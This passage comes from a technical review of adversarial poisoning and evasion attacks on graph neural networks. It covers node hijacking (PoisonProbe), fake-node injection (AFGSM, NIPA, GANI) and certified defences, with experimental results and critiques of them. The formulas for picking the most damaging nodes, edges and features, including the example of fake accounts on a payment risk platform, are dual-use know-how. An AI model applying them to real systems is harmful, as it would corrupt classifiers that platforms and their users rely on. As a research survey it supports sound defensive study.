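If the attacker can choose which node to hijack, Takahashi recommends the one with the highest "poisoning efficiency". Every direct neighbour of the target scores 1. For a node v further away, the score is

φ(v) = Σ φ(η) / n_η

where the sum runs over v's neighbours η that are one step nearer the target, and n_η is the number of neighbours that η has. Suppose the target has two neighbours, a with 2 connections and b with 10. A node reached only through a scores 1/2, one reached only through b scores 1/10, and one connected to both scores 0.6.

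For nodes two steps away, this is close to the weight that a linear GCN gives them. Multiplying out Â² for a target t and a node v two steps from it gives

[Â²]ₜᵥ = (1/√(dₜdᵥ)) · Σ 1/d_η

where the sum runs over the neighbours that t and v share. The factor dₜ is the same for every candidate. The score therefore leaves out only dᵥ, the hijacked node's own degree, apart from the extra 1 that a GCN adds to every degree.

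The omission did little harm in Takahashi's tests. For each of 200 random targets, Takahashi attacked from one node two steps away at each distinct score and compared the sizes of the changes required. Attacking from the node with the highest score required the smallest change for 85% of targets on Cora-ML and 90% on Citeseer. The table shows the results when the attacker used the best or worst nodes two steps away. "Other nodes" are those whose predicted label also changed, excluding the target and the hijacked nodes.

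| Graph | Hijacked nodes | Success | Mean size of change | Other nodes, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Highest score | 99.0% | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Cora-ML | Three highest | 98.0% | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Cora-ML | Lowest score | 89.5% | 44.7 | 23.1 |
| Citeseer | Highest score | 100% | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Citeseer | Three highest | 99.5% | 1.2 | 11.3 |
| Citeseer | Lowest score | 97.0% | 48.3 | 12.9 |

The row for three nodes on Cora-ML is odd, because an attacker with three nodes can always leave two of them alone. A perfect search would therefore never need a larger change than it would with the best node alone. Takahashi drew new targets for each case, so the targets for this row may have been harder. The coarse search for λ could also be responsible.

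The score depends only on the edges, so an attacker can choose the node without seeing the model. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also derives a strategy from random walks on the graph, for an attacker who can't see the model and has access to only a few nodes. The more recent *GAIM* (2024), another evasion attack on features, treats choosing the nodes and choosing the changes as one problem of maximising influence. It criticises earlier work for often making these choices separately, as PoisonProbe does.

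### Success at each distance

Takahashi did not use the score for the main results. Each figure below comes from 200 random combinations of a target, a class and a hijacked node at the stated distance.

| Layers in the GCN | Steps from the target | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 54% | 87% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 6% |
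| 4 | 4 | 17% | 64% |

An attack succeeded if the model assigned the target the chosen class. Takahashi presumably excluded cases where the model already did so before the attack. Otherwise, about one trial in seven on Cora-ML would have counted as a success without any change, even with the two-layer model and a node three steps from the target.

Success on Cora-ML falls steeply as the distance grows from two steps to four, with the attacker at the edge of the network's reach. But the model also changes from row to row, so distance may not be the only cause. Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, separated the two by training one eight-layer network per graph and varying the attacker's distance from the target. The attacker again altered a single node's features after training. The attack weakened with distance up to four steps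 and then levelled off. They suggest that a deep network learns to pass on little information in the layers it doesn't need.

Takahashi compared PoisonProbe with Nettack's influencer mode, limited to one neighbour. Nettack succeeded on 68% of targets on Cora-ML and 55% on Citeseer. It had the easier goal, since any wrong class counted as success, but it had to make whole changes one at a time, while PoisonProbe could adjust every feature by any fraction. Zügner and colleagues had reported much lower success rates even with five neighbours, but they capped the number of changes and retrained the model.

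The altered features cannot explain the 8% on Citeseer, and a similar 6% appears with three layers at four steps. In both cases the successes occur one step beyond the model's reach, and on the two-layer model they disappear one step further out. If they came from random changes in the predictions, or from targets that already had the chosen class, they would continue at greater distances. A more likely explanation is that some pairs were closer together than Takahashi's distances indicated. For instance, the distances may have followed the direction of citations while the model treated them as two-way, but the paper does not confirm this.

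### Collateral misclassifications

A change large enough to flip a label two steps away also affects the nodes in between, and usually many others around the hijacked node. Takahashi calls these extra errors infections. On Cora-ML, with randomly chosen hijacked nodes, attacks from one step away changed the labels of a median of 4 other nodes, and attacks from two steps away changed a median of 13.5. The means were higher, at 11.3 and 22.2, because a few attacks changed far more. Only 2% of the one-step attacks and none of the two-step attacks left every other label unchanged.

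This matters to an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed, so Takahashi added a penalty for each bystander whose original class loses its lead. The penalty lowered the mean from 11.3 to 9.3 at one step but only from 22.2 to 22.1 at two. A possible reason is that the formula, as printed, compares the bystander's original class with every class except c, the class the attacker wants the target to get. A bystander that switches to c therefore adds nothing to the penalty, even though the attack pushes nearby nodes towards c.

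### How large the changes are

PoisonProbe has no budget. Each feature only has to stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker may rewrite all of the hijacked node's features. Takahashi notes that one could impose a budget by rejecting any result that exceeds it.

Cora-ML has 1,433 features, so the largest possible size under the formula is √1,433, or about 37.9, and the mean of 44.7 for the worst node is impossible. Takahashi probably reported the squared size, which the software library adversarial-attacks-pytorch uses in its version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. If so, 44.7 means adding or deleting about 45 words, and 4.8 means about five. The average Cora paper has only about 19 of the 1,433 words, according to Finkelshtein and colleagues' figures.

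PoisonProbe can add a fraction of a word, although in these graphs a word is either present or absent. Adding 0.05 to each of 400 words gives a change with an L2 norm of 1, the same as adding one whole word. In a linear model with equally useful words, however, it has the effect of adding 20 whole words. With changes smaller than 1, Takahashi's attack succeeded in more than 90% of trials from one step away on Cora-ML and about 40% from two. No author could make any of these changes by editing a paper. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, make the same point about limits below 1, which allow no change to present-or-absent features. Fractional changes would suit sensor readings, but Takahashi tested only citation graphs.

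### Attacks limited to whole words

Finkelshtein and colleagues did impose a realistic limit: their attacker can add or delete only whole words in one node, up to 1% of the vocabulary, or 14 words on Cora. When the altered node was chosen at random from those within two hops of the target, the reach of a two-layer GCN, the attack forced a chosen label on 9.1% of Cora's test papers and 21.6% of Citeseer's. When the altered node was not a direct neighbour, the rates were 4.2% and 8.8%, far below PoisonProbe's 92% and 100%.

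An attacker who can choose the node does better. Choosing the target's neighbour with the fewest connections raised the rates to 17.0% and 30.9%. This rule uses the hijacked node's own degree, which is missing from Takahashi's score. The task is also easier when any wrong label counts as a success. Under that condition, attacks from nodes that were not direct neighbours reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 76.5% on Cora and from 68.5% to 61.2% on Citeseer.

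The word limit may not explain the whole gap. Finkelshtein and colleagues change one word at a time, following the gradient, and a better search might find combinations they missed. A certificate does not depend on a search, because it is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. Zügner and Günnemann computed certificates for an ordinary two-layer GCN and an attacker who can make up to 12 word changes anywhere within two steps of the target, including in the target itself. On Cora-ML, 54% of predictions were provably safe and about a quarter were provably vulnerable. On Citeseer, only 17% were provably safe and about two thirds were provably vulnerable. PoisonProbe's near-perfect success on Cora-ML thus depends on fractional or much larger changes. Citeseer is the easier graph to attack.

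### Defences against a single altered node

Zügner and Günnemann also trained models to keep a margin under the worst changes within the budget. This raised the provably safe share to 91% on Cora-ML and 76% on Citeseer, with almost no loss of accuracy. When Finkelshtein and colleagues attacked such a model from nodes that were not direct neighbours, accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on Cora and from 58.0% to 56.8% on Citeseer. This is very little damage, although they conclude that robust models are as vulnerable as ordinary ones. In their tests, however, the defence lowered accuracy on the clean Citeseer graph to 58.0%, compared with 68.5% for an ordinary GCN.

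Neither result covers an attacker who can rewrite a node completely. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) provides certificates for that case, again for evasion. The defence makes thousands of random copies of the graph, deleting some edges and masking all the features of some nodes in each, then takes a majority vote over the model's predictions. A rewritten node can affect the prediction on a copy only if its features reach the target in that copy.

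In one of their settings on Cora-ML, each edge is deleted with probability 0.31 and each node is masked with probability 0.794. A direct neighbour's features then reach the target in 0.69 × 0.206, or 14.2%, of copies. From two steps away through a single shared neighbour, both edges have to survive, so the figure is 9.8%. In the worst case, the attacker moves the votes from all of these copies from the leading class to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the leading class is ahead by more than twice that share, about 28 percentage points against the neighbour and 20 against the more distant node. With two shared neighbours, the distant node's features reach the target in 14.9% of copies, slightly more often than those of a direct neighbour with no other route to the target. The graph attention network used in this setting was 79% accurate.

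## Injecting nodes on or near one target: AFGSM

In AFGSM, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, the attacker adds a few new nodes to the graph so that one chosen target gets the wrong label. Unlike the attacks described so far, it changes no existing node or edge. It is a poisoning attack because the unlabeled fake nodes are already in the graph when the victim model trains.

### The greedy fake-node attack of 2018

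The idea appeared two years earlier in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, by a separate team, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018). Their attack started with fake nodes that had no edges or features. At each step, it used gradients to estimate how strongly each possible new edge and feature would push the targets towards a wrong class. It added the edge and the feature with the largest gradients, then repeated this until the budget ran out. The gradients came from the GCN under attack, so the attacker needed its weights.

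When attacking one target at a time, AFGSM added three fake nodes with about five edges each. With the GCN's weights fixed (evasion), accuracy on the targets was 8% on Cora and 9% on Citeseer. After retraining (poisoning), it was 9% and 20%. AFGSM also attacked 100 Cora targets together, adding 2.5% more nodes with about ten edges each. Accuracy fell from 81% to 3% with fixed weights and to 4% after retraining.

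The attack was much less effective on targets with many neighbours. In one evasion run on Citeseer, using a GCN with plain averaging, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for targets with at most five neighbours, and from 100% to 50% for those with 11 to 20. Every target with more than 20 neighbours was still classified correctly.

These fake nodes had labels as well as features and edges, so the attack assumes that the operator will train on labels the attacker supplied. AFGSM does not label its fake nodes. Wang and colleagues do not cite the 2018 paper, and the only earlier injection attack they discuss is NIPA, from 2019.

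### An approximate score for the target

Wang and colleagues pose the same bi-level problem as Metattack, but for one target. The attacker minimises the target's classification margin after the victim model has trained on the altered graph. Like Nettack, AFGSM avoids the inner training problem by training the linear surrogate Â²XW on the clean graph and keeping W fixed.

The attacker can add only a limited number of edges. Each fake node must have as many features as the average real node, and two features may appear together in a fake node only if they already do in some real node. Wang and colleagues dropped Nettack's test on degrees, so the attacker may give the target several times as many neighbours as it had before.

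To simplify the calculation further, AFGSM assumes that one new node leaves all existing degrees as they were. Let eᵥ be 1 if the new node links to node v and 0 otherwise, let x be its features, and let d_new be its number of edges plus one. The target's score for class k then becomes

Z′ₖ ≈ Zₖ + eₜ · Σ eᵥ XᵥWₖ / (d_new √(dₜdᵥ)) + p · xWₖ

p = (1/√(d_new dₜ)) · ( Σ eᵥ/dᵥ + eₜ/dₜ + eₜ/d_new )

The first line sums over all existing nodes, and the second sums over the target's neighbours. Zₖ is the target's score before the attack. The middle term covers features the new node relays to the target from the other nodes it links to. The last term covers the new node's own features, which reach the target with weight p.

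The assumption about degrees causes an error in 1/√dₜ that is larger for targets with few links. If a paper has two links and gains a third, dₜ rises from 3 to 4, and 1/√dₜ falls by 13%. This error can't change which class scores highest, because the factor multiplies the target's scores for every class equally. The remaining errors come from the target's weight on itself and from other nodes that gain an edge. AFGSM keeps these errors from building up by adding its fake nodes one at a time and updating the graph after each.

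### Choosing features and edges

The approximate score is linear in the new node's features. Setting feature i to 1 changes the margin between the true class c and the leading wrong class k by

p · (Wᵢ,c − Wᵢ,k)

Since p is never negative, any feature that favours k over c helps the attacker, wherever the new node is attached. The attacker can therefore list all the useful features from the signs of these differences, without a search. AFGSM (approximate fast gradient sign method) is named after an older attack on image classifiers that also uses only the sign of each gradient.

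The fake node can have only as many features as an average node, so AFGSM picks that many at random from the list, subject to the rule on pairs but regardless of how much each feature helps the attack. On Cora, the average paper has fewer than 20 of the 1,433 words, and the list probably contains hundreds.

For the edges, AFGSM first splits the edge budget at random among the fake nodes. It then computes a gradient for linking the new node to each existing node v, which is proportional to

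( eₜXᵥ / √(d_new dᵥ) + aₜᵥx / dᵥ ) · (W_c − Wₖ)

Here aₜᵥ is 1 if v is the target or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The fake node links to the nodes with the lowest values, up to its share of the budget. A node v can be useful if its features favour the wrong class, because the fake node relays them to the target. It can also be useful if it is next to the target, because it gives the fake features a second route there. Both effects are stronger when v has few connections.

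Wang and colleagues describe the score as linear in the edges too. This is strictly true only once the attacker has decided whether to connect the fake node to the target, because eₜ multiplies the other edges in the relay term.

### When the fake node cannot touch the target

Sometimes only an indirect attack is possible. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Facebook user who refuses friend requests from strangers without mutual friends. In the formula, this means setting eₜ to zero. The relay term disappears, because anything the fake node relays would now start three steps from the target, out of reach of two layers. The weight on the fake node's own features shrinks to

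p = (1/√(d_new dₜ)) · Σ 1/dᵥ

where the sum runs over the neighbours that the fake node shares with the target. This is the same weight that a linear GCN gives to any node two steps away, as in the analysis of PoisonProbe. A fake node that shares no neighbour with the target has no effect on it while the model's weights stay fixed.

The size of p then depends on how many other connections those neighbours have. The table lists p, calculated with AFGSM's approximation, for a target with two neighbours, a and b.

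| The fake node links to | a and b have no other neighbours | a and b have ten neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| the target | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| the target and a | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| a and b | 0.33 | 0.06 |

If a and b have no other neighbours, linking a fake node to both of them is almost as effective as linking it to the target. If they are well connected, an indirect fake node has only a small fraction of the influence of a direct one, because its features are averaged with those of many real nodes before they reach the target.

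When Wang and colleagues ran AFGSM without links to the target, it still fooled the victim models, but much less often than the direct version. They show this only in a plot, and reasonably conclude that the direct link matters a lot. On a social network, the indirect version could also be a first step towards the direct one. Once a fake account has befriended the target's friends, it shares friends with the target, so the privacy setting in their example would no longer block its friend request.

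### One-time and sequential injection

To compare AFGSM with older attacks, Wang and colleagues adapted Nettack, Metattack and FGSM to work with fake nodes. FGSM here chooses edges and features by their exact gradients, without AFGSM's approximation. They tried two ways of adding the nodes.

In one-time injection, the attacker first adds all the fake nodes and attaches some of them to the target, then treats them as ordinary nodes whose edges and features the attack may change. Nettack worked much better with all ten fake nodes attached at the start than with none. GCN accuracy on the targets fell to 24.8% instead of 48.0% on Citeseer, and to 32.4% instead of 42.4% on Cora. Metattack gained much less from attaching them all. Wang and colleagues write that every attack did best with all the nodes attached, but in their own results, FGSM did slightly better against a GCN with half attached.

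In sequential injection, the attacker adds one fake node and chooses its edges and features before adding the next. Each fake node has its own limit on edges. The table gives GCN accuracy on the targets after retraining, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Citeseer, one-time | Citeseer, sequential | Cora, one-time | Cora, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 24.8% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 31.6% |
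| Metattack | 10.4% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 24.8% |
| FGSM | 21.6% | 15.6% | 29.2% | 25.6% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit on each node helps FGSM by keeping it from adding many edges to one node because of a misleading gradient. Metattack's gradients are more reliable because they account for training, so the same limit mostly rules out good options. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. AFGSM has to add nodes one at a time in any case, because its formula describes the effect of a single new node.

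SeqGIA, a later attack by Chen and colleagues, also injects nodes in stages, but it does so because optimising all the possible edges together would take too much computation. It is an evasion attack on many targets at once, and in each round it selects the most vulnerable targets.

### Ten fake nodes against one target

In the main experiments, the attacker could add 10 fake nodes and 20 edges for each target. Wang and colleagues labelled 10% of the nodes for training, used another 10% for validation and added the fake nodes to the unlabelled remainder. They chose 50 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest and 30 at random. For each target, they retrained the victim model on the poisoned graph five times, from different random starts.

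They also tested AFGSM-ada, a version of the attack that retrains the surrogate after adding each fake node. The table below gives GCN accuracy on the targets. The GCN misclassified 7% to 12% of them without any attack (first row), and the later rows include those errors.

| | Citeseer | Cora | DBLP | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.2% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Random fake nodes | 77.2% | 86.8% | 71.2% | 84.8% |
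| Nettack, adapted | 24.8% | 32.4% | 26.8% | 15.2% |
| Metattack, adapted | 10.4% | 18.8% | – | – |
| FGSM | 15.6% | 25.6% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| AFGSM | 22.4% | 30.4% | 25.2% | 15.6% |
| AFGSM-ada | 10.4% | 21.2% | 21.6% | 13.6% |

Wang and colleagues could not run Metattack on PubMed or on DBLP, a citation graph of 16,766 papers, because both were too large for their machine. AFGSM was slightly stronger than Nettack on three of the four graphs and about equal on PubMed. Its approximation made it weaker than FGSM on three graphs, by five to seven points on the two small ones. AFGSM-ada, which retrains the surrogate, outperformed FGSM on Citeseer and Cora but not on PubMed, and it matched Metattack on Citeseer.

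It is less clear why retraining helps. Unlabelled fake nodes can change the surrogate's weights only if they are near a labelled node, and at most one node in ten has a label. Retraining may also help because each run starts from different random weights, so the ten fake nodes are not all fitted to the quirks of a single model. Nettack gained almost nothing from retraining. Its accuracy figure went from 24.8% to 25.6% on Citeseer and from 32.4% to 30.4% on Cora.

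The budget is generous. The average paper has 3.5 links in this version of Citeseer and 4.1 in this version of Cora, so ten fake nodes attached to it would outnumber its real neighbours by more than two to one. The random baseline suggests that adding many fake nodes is not enough by itself, but the result is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues say that the baseline's fake nodes link to existing nodes at random. On DBLP, 20 random edges would almost never land near a given target, yet accuracy fell by 17 points. The random nodes were therefore probably attached to the target too. If so, the large gap between random and planned nodes comes mainly from the choice of features.

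The choice of targets also favours the attacker, because it follows the scheme that Ngo and colleagues criticise for including too few high-degree nodes. They tested only modification attacks, but the 2018 results by degree suggest that the scheme also favours injection attacks.

All the attacks in the table used a GCN-style surrogate, and they transferred unevenly to other models. AFGSM-ada lowered the accuracy of a graph attention network from 80.4% to 12.8% on Citeseer, but only from 78.8% to 38.8% on Cora, where Metattack lowered it to 19.6%. Against DeepWalk, AFGSM-ada left 48.4% of targets correctly classified on Citeseer and 58.8% on Cora.

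### Run time and edges alone

The main argument for AFGSM is its speed. Its computation for each fake node grows linearly with the number of nodes in the graph, while the computation for each edge in FGSM and Metattack grows with the square of that number. Wang and colleagues timed the attacks on subgraphs of DBLP with 1,000 to 15,000 nodes. AFGSM was the fastest, followed by Nettack and then FGSM, and its run time barely rose with the size of the graph. Metattack took up to 3,000 times as long as AFGSM and could not run on more than 13,000 nodes. In a separate test on Reddit, FGSM failed above about 30,000 nodes.

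AFGSM-ada loses some of this advantage because adding ten fake nodes requires ten training runs for every target. Wang and colleagues note that training the model takes longer than planning the attack on very large graphs.

The largest test was on a sample of Reddit with 149,177 posts and 5.2 million edges. An attacker could hardly control the preprocessing that produces the posts' features, so AFGSM chose only the edges. The budget for a target of degree d was d/2 fake nodes and d new edges, or about 35 fake nodes and 70 edges for a post of average degree. AFGSM lowered GCN accuracy on the targets from 86.0% to 57.2%, while random fake nodes left it at 86.0%. DeepWalk's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 89.2%.

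An attack can work without designed features because of the relay term. With two edges per fake node on average, a fake node can link to the target and to one real post from another class. That post's features then reach the target through the fake node. The share of targets that changed label was still much smaller than on the citation graphs, where the attacker could also set the fake nodes' features.

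Wang and colleagues compared the two versions more directly on the small graphs by giving the fake nodes features sampled from real nodes. The attack still succeeded, but much less often than with designed features. Zügner and colleagues had found features relatively unimportant for Nettack, but Nettack can make only small changes to an existing node's features, whereas an attacker who creates a node can choose all of its features.

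### One fake node with one edge

Ten new followers in a short time may attract attention. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) therefore tested AFGSM as an evasion attack, with one fake node and one edge per target. On Citeseer, a GCN misclassified 22.0% of targets without an attack, 24.1% with a random fake node and 84.6% with AFGSM.

One node thus caused a higher misclassification rate here than ten did in the original tests, where the GCN misclassified 77.6% of targets on the same graph. The experiments differ in how they chose targets, how many training labels they used and whether they retrained the victim, so the cause is uncertain, but the choice of features is a likely one. Tao and colleagues gave the fake node the words with the largest gradients, whereas the original AFGSM draws at random from all the useful words and must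 also follow the rule on pairs.

They also looked for the best possible attack by optimising the features and the edge together for each target. With the same number of words, the optimised attack reached 87.0%, so AFGSM's shortcut weakens the attack only slightly against a GCN on a graph whose features are words. With as many words as the longest paper in the graph, the optimised attack reached 95.0%.

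AFGSM did worse outside the setting it was designed for. On Citeseer, it made a graph attention network misclassify 57.1% of targets, and 38.6% when the attacker had only a GCN as surrogate. On a sample of Reddit, whose features are continuous, it made a GCN misclassify 68.6% of targets, while the optimised attack reached 100%. To avoid a new optimisation for every target, Tao and colleagues trained a neural network, G-NIA, to produce the fake node's features and choose its edge. G-NIA reached 99.9% on Reddit and was about 500 times as fast as the optimised attack.

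Tao and colleagues prefer evasion to poisoning because poisoning attacks that inject nodes usually label them, and an outsider may not know how the operator assigns labels. This objection is fair for the 2018 attack but doesn't apply to AFGSM, whose fake nodes have no labels.

Recent work still relies on the direct link. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, from July 2026, describes an evasion attack that always connects its one fake node to the target and learns from the victim model's prediction scores. It made models misclassify up to about 94% of targets on PubMed. The attack includes a component for choosing further edges, but the main comparison allowed only one edge, the link to the target, so this component had no effect there.

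## Fake accounts that enter the training data: NIPA and its successors

AFGSM can use ten fake nodes against a single target, whereas NIPA (Node Injection Poisoning Attack) spreads its fake nodes across the graph to try to lower the model's accuracy on all the unlabelled nodes. The fake nodes carry false labels, and the victim model trains on them together with the real nodes. Sun, Wang and colleagues introduced NIPA in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and published a revised version in 2020 as *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections*. The revised version gives the example of a payment platform such as Alipay, which estimates how risky each user is. An attacker registers fake accounts, sends friend requests to real users and waits for the platform to train on the enlarged graph.

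### Injection as a sequence of decisions

The attacker chooses edges and labels for the fake nodes so that a model trained on the altered graph misclassifies as many unlabelled nodes as possible. This is Metattack's bi-level problem, except that the attacker adds labelled nodes instead of changing existing edges. NIPA uses reinforcement learning instead of Metattack's gradients, which are unreliable for edges. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns which actions lead to higher rewards.

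This requires treating the attack as a Markov decision process, a series of steps in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In NIPA, the state is the current graph together with the fake nodes' labels. Each episode starts with all the fake nodes present, with random labels and no edges. Each action adds one edge and sets one label, and the episode ends when the edge budget runs out. The agent then starts again from the clean graph. The order of the edges doesn't affect the final graph, but adding them one at a time lets the agent take account of the effects of earlier edges.

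Even one action has a huge number of options, so NIPA splits it into three parts:

1. Pick a fake node.
2. Pick a partner for it, either a real node or another fake one.
3. Set the fake node's label.

On Cora-ML, with 281 fake nodes (10% of the original graph), there are 281 × 3,091 × 7 combinations, or about 6.1 million. The agent chooses one part at a time, so it compares only 281 + 3,091 + 7 = 3,379 options. But it picks a fake node before considering any partners, so it can miss the best combination.

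### Three Q-networks and a +1/−1 reward

The agent learns by Q-learning. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues as well as possible. The best Q-values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state after action a, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. A reward 22 steps away counts for only a tenth of its value, while an episode on Cora-ML has about 1,600 steps, so the agent looks only a short way ahead.

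NIPA trains three neural networks to estimate Q-values, one for each part of the action. The first scores every fake node, given a summary of the current state. The second scores every possible partner for the chosen fake node. The third scores every label for that fake node, and its scores don't depend on the partner. At each stage the agent normally takes the option with the highest score, but during training it sometimes picks at random to keep exploring.

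The attacker does not know the victim model, so it computes the reward with a simulated classifier trained on the current graph. The agent gets +1 if its last action increased the classifier's errors and −1 if it did not. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because accuracy barely changes between steps, which makes the raw difference an unstable signal. But the rule ignores how much damage an edge does. If one edge causes 50 new errors and the next two each remove one, the classifier makes 48 more errors, yet the undiscounted rewards add up to −1.

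The 2019 version of the paper counts these errors on a validation set, while the 2020 version counts them on the training nodes. Both versions report identical accuracy figures, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The validation set seems more plausible, since a GCN can fit even random labels on its training nodes almost perfectly, which would leave few errors to count.

### Accuracy across the whole graph

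Sun and colleagues gave fake nodes the same average number of edges as real nodes. On Cora-ML, adding fake nodes equal to 10% of the real ones therefore adds about 1,600 edges, a fifth of the number already there. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on all unlabelled nodes after training on the poisoned graph, averaged over five random splits. The percentages in the headings are the number of fake nodes as a share of the number of real ones.

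| | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 10% | Cora-ML, 1% | Cora-ML, 10% | PubMed, 1% | PubMed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.3% | 77.3% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Random edges | 75.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 75.6% | 84.9% | 77.0% |
| Edges favouring high-degree nodes | 75.8% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 77.4% | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Fast gradient attack | 71.3% | 66.9% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 84.2% | 75.5% |
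| NIPA, random labels | 71.9% | 63.0% | 80.4% | 72.1% | 84.1% | 70.4% |
| NIPA | 70.1% | 62.0% | 79.0% | 69.8% | 82.4% | 69.0% |

The fast gradient attack starts with edges that favour high-degree nodes, then adds or removes edges according to their gradients. Like the two simpler baselines, it uses random labels.

NIPA did the most damage on every graph at both budgets. The most surprising result is on Citeseer at the 1% budget, where about 21 fake nodes with some 75 edges lowered the GCN's accuracy by seven points, equivalent to about 120 more misclassified papers. Metattack, which can change edges between existing papers, needed about 180 edge changes on the same graph to raise the error rate by six points.

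Other researchers have had trouble checking these results. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) left NIPA out of their comparison in *GANI* because NIPA had no official code. Using the same proportions of training and test nodes as Sun and colleagues, their GCN reached 72.9% accuracy on the clean Citeseer graph, compared with 77.3% for Sun and colleagues.

NIPA did more harm when each fake node had more edges, and when Sun and colleagues removed edges from the original graph before attacking. A fake neighbour has more influence on a real node that has few other neighbours. The attack also created many triangles (three nodes that all link to one another). With 10% fake nodes on PubMed, the number of triangles rose from 12,520 to about 14,900. Random edges would form very few triangles in such a sparse graph, so the agent seems to have learned to attach fake nodes to pairs of nodes that are already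 linked, which gives the fake node two routes to each of them.

### How much the labels contribute

The variant with random labels suggests that the choice of label matters little. The table splits the accuracy loss at 10% into three parts, in percentage points.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fake nodes with random edges and labels | 5.8 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Choosing the edges | 8.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
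| Choosing the labels as well | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Choosing the edges caused more than half of the damage on Citeseer, while adding random fake nodes caused more than half on the other two graphs. Choosing the labels increased the damage in all twelve combinations of graph and budget, but at the 10% budget the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

The labels may still cause much of the harm, because random labels are false labels too. Sun and colleagues trained on 10% of the real nodes, so when the fake nodes also equal 10% of the graph, the attacker supplies half of all the training labels. None of the variants in the table leaves the fake nodes unlabelled, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the edges from the effect of so many false labels.

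The fake nodes' features are another possible cause. Each fake node gets the average features of the real nodes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Sun and colleagues describe the result as similar to real features, but Fang and colleagues point out that the noise can dominate. In Cora, each paper contains so few of the possible words that the average feature value is only about 0.013, so noise of this size would make the fake nodes easy to spot.

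GANI partly shows what happens without false labels or noisy features. It is also a poisoning attack on the whole graph, but the training loss in its formulas includes only real labels. Each fake node gets the most common features of a randomly chosen class. A genetic algorithm then searches for neighbours in other classes, combining and mutating sets of edges and keeping those that cause the most errors in a linear surrogate trained on the clean graph. When two sets cause the same number of errors, it chooses the one that reduces homophily more.

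With 5% fake nodes, GANI lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.8% on Cora-ML and from 86.5% to 83.9% on PubMed. At the same percentage, NIPA lowered it from 85.4% to 74.6% on Cora-ML and from 85.6% to 76.5% on PubMed. Sun and colleagues' random baseline lowered accuracy on PubMed by 4.1 points, more than GANI did with carefully chosen edges. The two papers differ in other ways, but the false labels and noisy features probably account for much of NIPA's apparent strength.

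It is also unclear how the false information reaches the unlabelled nodes. Sun and colleagues' formula measures errors on the poisoned graph, but they write that the fake nodes appear only in the training phase. If the fake nodes were removed before the model made its predictions, all the damage came through the learned weights. Otherwise, some of it came from averaging in the fake nodes' features.

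### Comparing whole-graph and single-target results

The 15-point loss that NIPA causes is hard to compare with the single-target results, which look stronger. In an evasion attack, Tao and colleagues made a GCN misclassify between 95% and 100% of targets using one fake node and one edge per target. These experiments give each target its own budget and measure only whether that target changes label. With 10% fake nodes, NIPA has one fake node for every eight unlabelled nodes, and its score includes all the nodes far from any fake node.

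NIPA causes more errors per fake node than AFGSM. On Cora-ML, NIPA caused about 350 extra errors with 281 fake nodes, or 1.2 per fake node. AFGSM used ten fake nodes for each target and raised the misclassification rate on Cora by 62 percentage points, or about 0.06 extra errors per fake node. At ten fake nodes per target, attacking every unlabelled paper in Cora-ML would take more than 22,000 fake nodes, eight times the size of the graph. NIPA can also look for the nodes whose predicted class is easiest to change, while a single-target attacker has to change the prediction for a particular node.

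Two later papers tested attacks in settings they were not designed for, and the attacks did badly. Fang and colleagues adapted AFGSM to the whole graph by giving each fake node a random target. With 5% fake nodes on Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 82.4%. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, did the reverse, giving NIPA one fake node and one edge per target in an evasion test. A GCN's misclassification rate rose from 18.4% to 18.6% on Cora and stayed at 21.1% on Citeseer. When NIPA used features from Ju and colleagues' own attack, the rates reached 25.3% and 33.5%, so designed features matter a great deal when the attacker has only one node.

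### Whether an operator would trust the labels

In NIPA's set-up, the operator has labels for only a fifth of its real accounts, yet it accepts a label for every new fake one. How plausible this is depends on where the labels come from. Researchers may choose the subject categories of their own papers, and sellers may choose the categories of their products, so an attacker can easily supply false labels there. A platform that estimates users' risk, as in Sun and colleagues' example, would normally assign the labels itself. An attacker might still earn a "low-risk" label by behaving well for a while, but would have to do so separately for each account.

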